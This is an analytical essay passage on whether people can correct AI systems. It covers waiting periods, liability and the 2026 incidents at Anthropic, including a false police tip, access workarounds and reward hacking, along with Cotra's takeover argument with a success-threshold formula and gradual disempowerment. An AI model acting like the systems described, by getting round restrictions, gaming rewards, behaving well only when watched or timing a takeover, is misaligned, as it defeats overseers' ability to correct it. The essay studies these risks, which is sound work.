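The delay may barely slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A second measure, which could do more, is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, AI research would become fully automated about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

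In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not independent of the project's. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much more checking people can do. A hundred people who spend six weeks on security and alignment supply about 12 person-years of work, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would. Whether that work improves oversight depends on what they do with the time.

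OpenAI has also paused training its models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the pause. An AI system had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The headline refers to a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes this pressure on companies and countries. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development.

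Each pause was a single decision about a training run, which a chief executive can make quickly. A training run is easy to hold back because everyone knows when it starts. Nobody decides in the same way whether to hold back thousands of ordinary code changes a day, and neither pause required engineers to read those changes more carefully. The fifth premise therefore looks too strong for a company's largest decisions but more plausible for its routine work.

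The pauses also depended on the people in charge, who could end them if a rival got ahead. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### What liability and legal duties could add

Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms pay for the damage that their unchecked agents cause. In the earlier example, a firm that had to pay for all the damage would expect to lose $100 on each unchecked piece of work and make $50 on each checked one, so it would pay for the check. If the check caught only half the faults, the firm would expect to lose $50 on each piece even with the check, so it would do best to hold the work back until the agents or the checks improved. Liability can therefore make an organisation slow down without any official setting its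 pace.

Liability works less well when the damage is hard to trace or larger than the firm can pay. If victims can trace only one fault in five to the firm, its expected payment falls from $200 to $40, and skipping the $50 check is profitable again. The same happens if the firm has only $4,000 to lose. The damage from a catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, and nobody may be left who is able to sue. Insurance can help with losses that are more than the firm can pay but less than catastrophic, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to ask how many faults a firm's reviewers catch before it sets the premium. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) predicts that firms will compete on their ability to guarantee their agents' work in this way.

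The standard of liability also affects whether firms slow down for review. Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm however careful it was, so it gains from every fault its reviewers catch. Under a negligence standard it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accept a human signature as reasonable care, the cheapest way to comply is to hire people to sign. A duty to provide oversight has the same weakness if, like Article 14 of the European AI Act, it sets no minimum for what the overseer must catch.

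Outside inspectors could check whether sign-offs reflect real review, but they need some power over the company. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei for comparing METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf argues that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish an unfavourable review, which may embarrass a company, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run.

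Amodei has since proposed laws that would go further. They would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help develop its successors.

A waiting period that binds every American company removes much of the prisoner's dilemma among them, because none loses its place by waiting, but it does nothing about foreign rivals. Lifland supports the idea but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. A company could also leave a new model untouched for 60 days and learn nothing about it, so how much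 the wait helps oversight depends on how thoroughly evaluators test the model before it ends.

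## The power to correct in practice

After an evaluator finds a fault during a waiting period, someone still has to correct it. According to Premise 6, people with formal authority cannot correct much without informed review. The AI companies' attempts at correction in 2026 provide some evidence on this.

### Five steps

Correcting an AI system takes five steps. People have to notice that it is doing something unwanted, diagnose the cause, decide on a remedy, apply it and make sure it works. Any of these steps can fail even when the people in charge keep all their formal powers.

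Suppose AI agents do the purchasing for a group of hospitals and start ordering surgical gloves that tear. Nurses complain, but the AI system that sorts complaints marks theirs as routine, so the director may not notice. If she does notice, she may be unable to tell whether the cause is a dishonest supplier, an instruction to save money or a flaw in the model. If she finds the cause, her finance department may persuade her that changing suppliers is too expensive. If she orders the change anyway, the agents at some hospitals may keep following their old instructions. Even if every agent complies, they may switch to another brand that tears just as easily, because their training still rewards low prices.

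If each of the five steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole correction succeeds 59% of the time. A director who no longer understands purchasing might notice only half of the faults and diagnose only half of those. She would then correct 18% of all faults, even if the other three steps still succeeded 90% of the time.

Delays add up as well. If a fault occurs 100 times a day and the five steps take 30 days, it will occur 3,000 times before anyone removes it. If the agents work ten times as fast, people have to finish the steps in three days to keep the number at 3,000.

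### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, a copy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's form, posing as someone who might know something about one of the murders. The police did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it.

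CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates Anthropic's message to October 7, 81 days after the tip. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip and to tell the police.

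The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data without the required access token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

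The order in which Anthropic searched explains part of the delay. Its review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Staff looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins Anthropic had already reported, and only then for milder ones. That order was sensible, and it meant that a false tip would be found late. But serious incidents can also go unnoticed for a long time, as the January break-in did.

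Once Anthropic knew about the cases, it acted more quickly. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The company says the tools blocked every case in the report. This is a weak test, because engineers who design a tool after seeing the cases will make sure it covers them. Rijo also points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't tell how often Claude behaves this way.

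Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely, but people will only find out whether the change works by looking for the same behaviour in later models.

The incident shows a long delay at the first step, in a company that keeps transcripts and has a large safety staff. It doesn't show that people were unable to correct the fault once they found it. The tip did no known harm, but that was because of how the site handled spam, not because of Anthropic's oversight.

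### Corrections that worked

Anthropic has also corrected faults before they spread. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes strange behaviour that staff noticed in February while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

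This correction discarded little training because people noticed the problem early. If they had noticed after 90 days, going back would have discarded 30 times as much. The correction also depended on people understanding what was happening, because someone who saw only the model's rising scores would probably have let the training continue.

By spring Anthropic was creating training environments (artificial tasks with a way of scoring the results) faster than it could check them. A person had to decide about each environment the monitors flagged, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments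 in use and returned them to use only after fixing them.

These corrections were incomplete. In some cases a monitor correctly flagged a problem but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the later break-ins.

The February and April episodes are evidence against any claim that people have already lost the power to correct AI systems. They are a weaker objection to premise 6, because the people who made the corrections were well informed.

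### Coarse and fine controls

How much understanding a correction requires depends on the control that people use.

| Control | What people must know to use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or access to computing | Which machines to stop | Stops good work along with bad |
| Cutting a budget | How much the systems spend | Agents may decide what to give up |
| Returning to an earlier model | Roughly when the fault began | The earlier model may have the same fault |
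| Changing one policy | What the policy does and how agents will respond | Agents may get the same result another way |
| Changing a model's aims by training | What it aims at now, and whether training has changed that | The model may learn to behave well only when people are watching |

Control over electrical power and budgets is coarse, and people keep almost all of it when they no longer understand the AIs' work. They lose the much finer control of changing a policy or a model's aims, because that requires diagnosing the fault first. Returning to an earlier model falls between the two.

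Coarse controls can be effective. A central bank can slow a whole economy by raising interest rates, although its staff understand very few of the firms affected. It can judge when to do this because it has a reasonably reliable inflation figure that the firms don't produce themselves. People who govern AI copies with budgets and limits on computing would need similar figures, such as how many patients die after surgery or how much electricity the data centres use. If the copies also supply these figures, as in Christiano's story about colluding auditors, people may have a working control but not know when to use it. Keeping some independent human inspectors to collect a few important figures would be much cheaper than reviewing all the work.

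A figure like this shows only faults large enough to change it. It would not have shown one false police tip, and a slow drift may not show up in it for many years.

### The rising cost of switching off

A control can also remain available but become too expensive to use. Suppose AI does 10% of a country's work, and people could quickly take back 80% of that share. Switching the AI off would reduce the country's output by 2%. If AI later did 60% of the work and people could take back only 30% of that share, switching it off would reduce output by 42%.

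This changes how much evidence people need before they act. Suppose a year-long shutdown would certainly prevent a possible disaster that would cost ten years' output. If the shutdown costs 2% of a year's output, it is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%, but if it costs 42%, the chance has to exceed 4.2%. People have to produce this stronger evidence while understanding the systems less than they did before.

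The calculation is rough. It leaves out how jobs depend on one another. For example, a hospital can't make full use of its surgeons if its supply system has stopped. A government that feared human extinction would also act on a much smaller chance, if it could withstand the losses and its rivals did the same.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect that people's ability to take work back from AI will decline early. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less incentive to invest in the skills for it, so they may stop training people before any AI can do the work. The resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary. Christiano's imagined collective of 100 billion AI workers is the extreme case of this reliance on automation.

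Dependence alone doesn't imply a loss of control, though. Modern cities can't do without electricity, yet engineers can repair the grid one part at a time. AI work may be similar. The usual replacement for a faulty model is an earlier one, which may be only slightly worse, and a country with several independent suppliers can stop using one of them. Dependence is most dangerous when every available model has the same fault, or when nobody can tell which models have it.

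Nominal oversight could end in catastrophe in two ways. AI systems could take advantage of people's inability to correct them, or people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state without anyone plotting it.

### When taking control pays

Cotra argued for the first route in *Without specific countermeasures*. Her argument continues the story of the company Magma and its model Alex after people have lost track of what the copies are doing. It has four main premises.

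1. Training on many different tasks makes Alex a creative planner that understands how Magma trains and judges it.
2. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so deception sometimes earns more reward than honesty. While people are in control, Alex therefore does best by always appearing safe and deceiving its judges only when it can get away with it.
3. After deployment, people still give rewards, but their control over the details weakens. Alex can now get more reward by taking control of the rewards and stopping anyone from changing them back.
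4. Taking control would also serve almost any other aim, because it would give Alex lasting freedom and resources. The argument therefore works even if Alex doesn't care about reward itself.

Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not, though not certain, if her three assumptions about Magma held.

A simple calculation shows the role of oversight in this argument. Suppose Alex values continued obedience at *O*, a successful takeover at *S* and a failed attempt at *F*. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than

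(*O* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

With *O* at 80, *S* at 100 and *F* at 0, a misaligned system will wait to act until its chance of success is above 80%. Effective review keeps the chance below this level, so the system may behave well as long as review works. When oversight becomes nominal, the system may have a reason to act, even though its aims have not changed.

The formula also helps explain why punishment might not solve the problem. If Magma punishes a failed attempt so heavily that *F* falls to −100, Alex will wait until its chance of success exceeds 90%. Cotra expected a company like Magma to respond to a failed attempt with a large negative reward. She thought this would probably make Alex more patient and its behaviour harder to understand, so people would get fewer warnings.

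Reverting to a version from before the model learned the behaviour, as Anthropic did in February, avoids teaching it that lesson. Anthropic also reports adapting one of its monitors for use in training to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the monitor. Both measures go beyond the basic safety effort that Cotra assumed.

The weakest part of her argument is the step from cheating on tasks to planning a takeover. Training may give a model a habit of cheating without giving it any aim beyond the task. In a relevant Anthropic experiment, researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its restricted computing environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons in order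 to satisfy an automatic grader.

This supports the claim that rewarding small deceptions can lead to much worse behaviour, including an attempt to control the reward. But the model was still trying to score well on its tasks, and the report does not describe a patient plan to take power. Several publicly available models, and the same model before this training, behaved better in the cybersecurity simulations. Better training environments therefore seem to help, and someone has to be able to tell which ones are better.

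METR judged that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, which also fits this argument. If Cotra is right, good behaviour by a system that couldn't succeed is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. They write that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. All three also depend on people's work, so they function better when people are healthy, educated and reasonably satisfied. In their view, AI could end that dependence and weaken people's deliberate influence.

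In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers therefore influence what firms produce by spending their wages. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale. Strikes become less effective because employers can replace strikers with AI. Harmful industries that now struggle to hire good staff can use AI instead. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

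The argument also requires that people fail to stop the process. Firms that keep close human oversight would lose business to firms that delegate more to AI. Rich companies could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for governments to protect human workers. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

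In this account, a correction often fails at the third or fourth step. An executive may understand that handing another department over to AI will reduce human influence, but approve it anyway because refusing would ruin her firm without stopping other firms from doing the same. Better review of the AI's work would not help her, nor would an AI that did exactly what she asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

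Where the paper does discuss oversight, it says that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely. It cites Christiano's 2019 essay for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

Critics can reply that people do not need to work to have power. Shareholders and landlords receive income without working, and voters can tax AI companies. If the economy grew fivefold and the government distributed 30% of output equally, each person would receive one and a half times today's output per head. Pensioners do little paid work but are among the most influential voters in many democracies. Norway's government has received enormous oil revenues without becoming less answerable to its citizens.

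These examples show that people who lose their work don't always lose their influence, but they don't show that losing it is unlikely. Pensioners live in countries that still need the labour of everyone else. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and many other oil states are autocracies. If a few people own most of the AI, the income from it may protect only them. The tax is affordable, but it has to pass while voters still have enough power to make governments collect it.

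Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that people would notice the process and organise to stop it. They answer that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, so it is hard to use any one of the three to protect the others. Their answer is plausible but is the least certain part of the argument. Governments have sometimes accepted large economic costs to protect groups that can vote, and the claim that governments would permanently lose this ability needs more support than the claim that firms would face pressure to automate.

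### Rulers and their officials

Rulers have long governed through people who knew more than they did. The sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, whether the master was a monarch, a parliament or the people. Officials increased their advantage by keeping what they knew secret. Yet states with powerful bureaucracies have changed course many times, so a ruler's ignorance of the details doesn't make correction impossible.

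Weber also argued that such an organisation is hard to remove because a country can't easily replace its trained officials or do without them. An occupying army could keep the administration running and replace only the people at the top. With AI copies, whoever held the highest position could likewise redirect an enormous workforce. That would help a newly elected president take charge, but it would also help someone who had seized power.

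Rulers managed by finding other sources of information. In his political writings of 1918, Weber argued that parliament should have the right to investigate the administration and question experts under oath in front of the responsible officials. A minister can also ask a rival department, a retired official or a newspaper. She does not need to know as much as her officials if enough well-informed people have a reason to contradict them.

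AI copies could weaken this protection. Human officials think no faster than their minister, belong to the same society and live under the laws they write. They disagree with one another, and some leak information. Copies with the same weights may all make the same mistake or, if they are misaligned, have the same reason to hide it. If copies take over a department's work, there would eventually be no retired officials left to explain how it is done.

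In other respects AI is easier to investigate than a civil service. A company can record everything an agent reads and writes. Anthropic is studying the break-ins by rerunning models in the same situation with particular details changed, and by examining their internal states. A parliamentary committee cannot rerun an official's decision with one fact changed. These methods could make diagnosis much better than Weber's parliament could have hoped for, although at the end of August Anthropic had still not answered important questions, such as how far the models had realised that they were on the real internet.

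The comparison therefore shows only that rulers can correct experts they don't fully understand when they have independent sources of information.

### How people could know whom to trust

The most direct reply to premise 6 is that a trustworthy AI would report its own faults and accept correction. People would not have to notice or diagnose much, so limited human review would do little harm. If such systems existed and did most of the work, this reply would largely answer Cotra's argument, but it would help less against gradual disempowerment. Honest AI advisers could warn people early and suggest agreements between companies or countries, but any executive who held back alone would still lose business.

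The reply depends entirely on the AI being trustworthy, and people can responsibly rely on that reply only if they have good grounds to believe the AI is. The objection that owners and voters keep coarse control depends less on the AI's trustworthiness. A power switch also works on a misaligned system, unless the system can stop people from using it, but people need accurate information to know when to shut the system down. The comparison with bureaucracy depends on independent informants, who may include AI systems if their faults and aims differ enough.

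Good behaviour is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that an untrustworthy system would have behaved worse. Suppose people are 90% confident that a model is trustworthy, and a trustworthy model always passes a certain test. If an untrustworthy model would recognise the test and pass it 95% of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to 90.5%. If it could not distinguish the test from ordinary work and would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises their confidence to 97.8%. A year of good behaviour under review that the model knows to be nominal may therefore be better evidence than a year under careful review, but only if someone can check afterwards that the behaviour was good.

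People therefore need some effective review to establish trust, but they don't need to review everything. They can plant faults in an agent's own work and see whether it reports them. If they plant 300 and it reports them all, they can be 95% confident that it would report at least 99% of similar faults in similar conditions. They can compare the agent's explanations with what researchers find inside the model. They can also have specialists spend weeks checking a small random sample of ordinary work that the agent has described as sound.

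None of this gives much assurance about faults the specialists can't recognise, or about a choice the agent will face only once, such as whether to resist being switched off. The evidence also goes out of date with each new model, which may have different aims even if the same company trained it to do the same job. People therefore have to repeat the tests before a new model takes over the old one's work.
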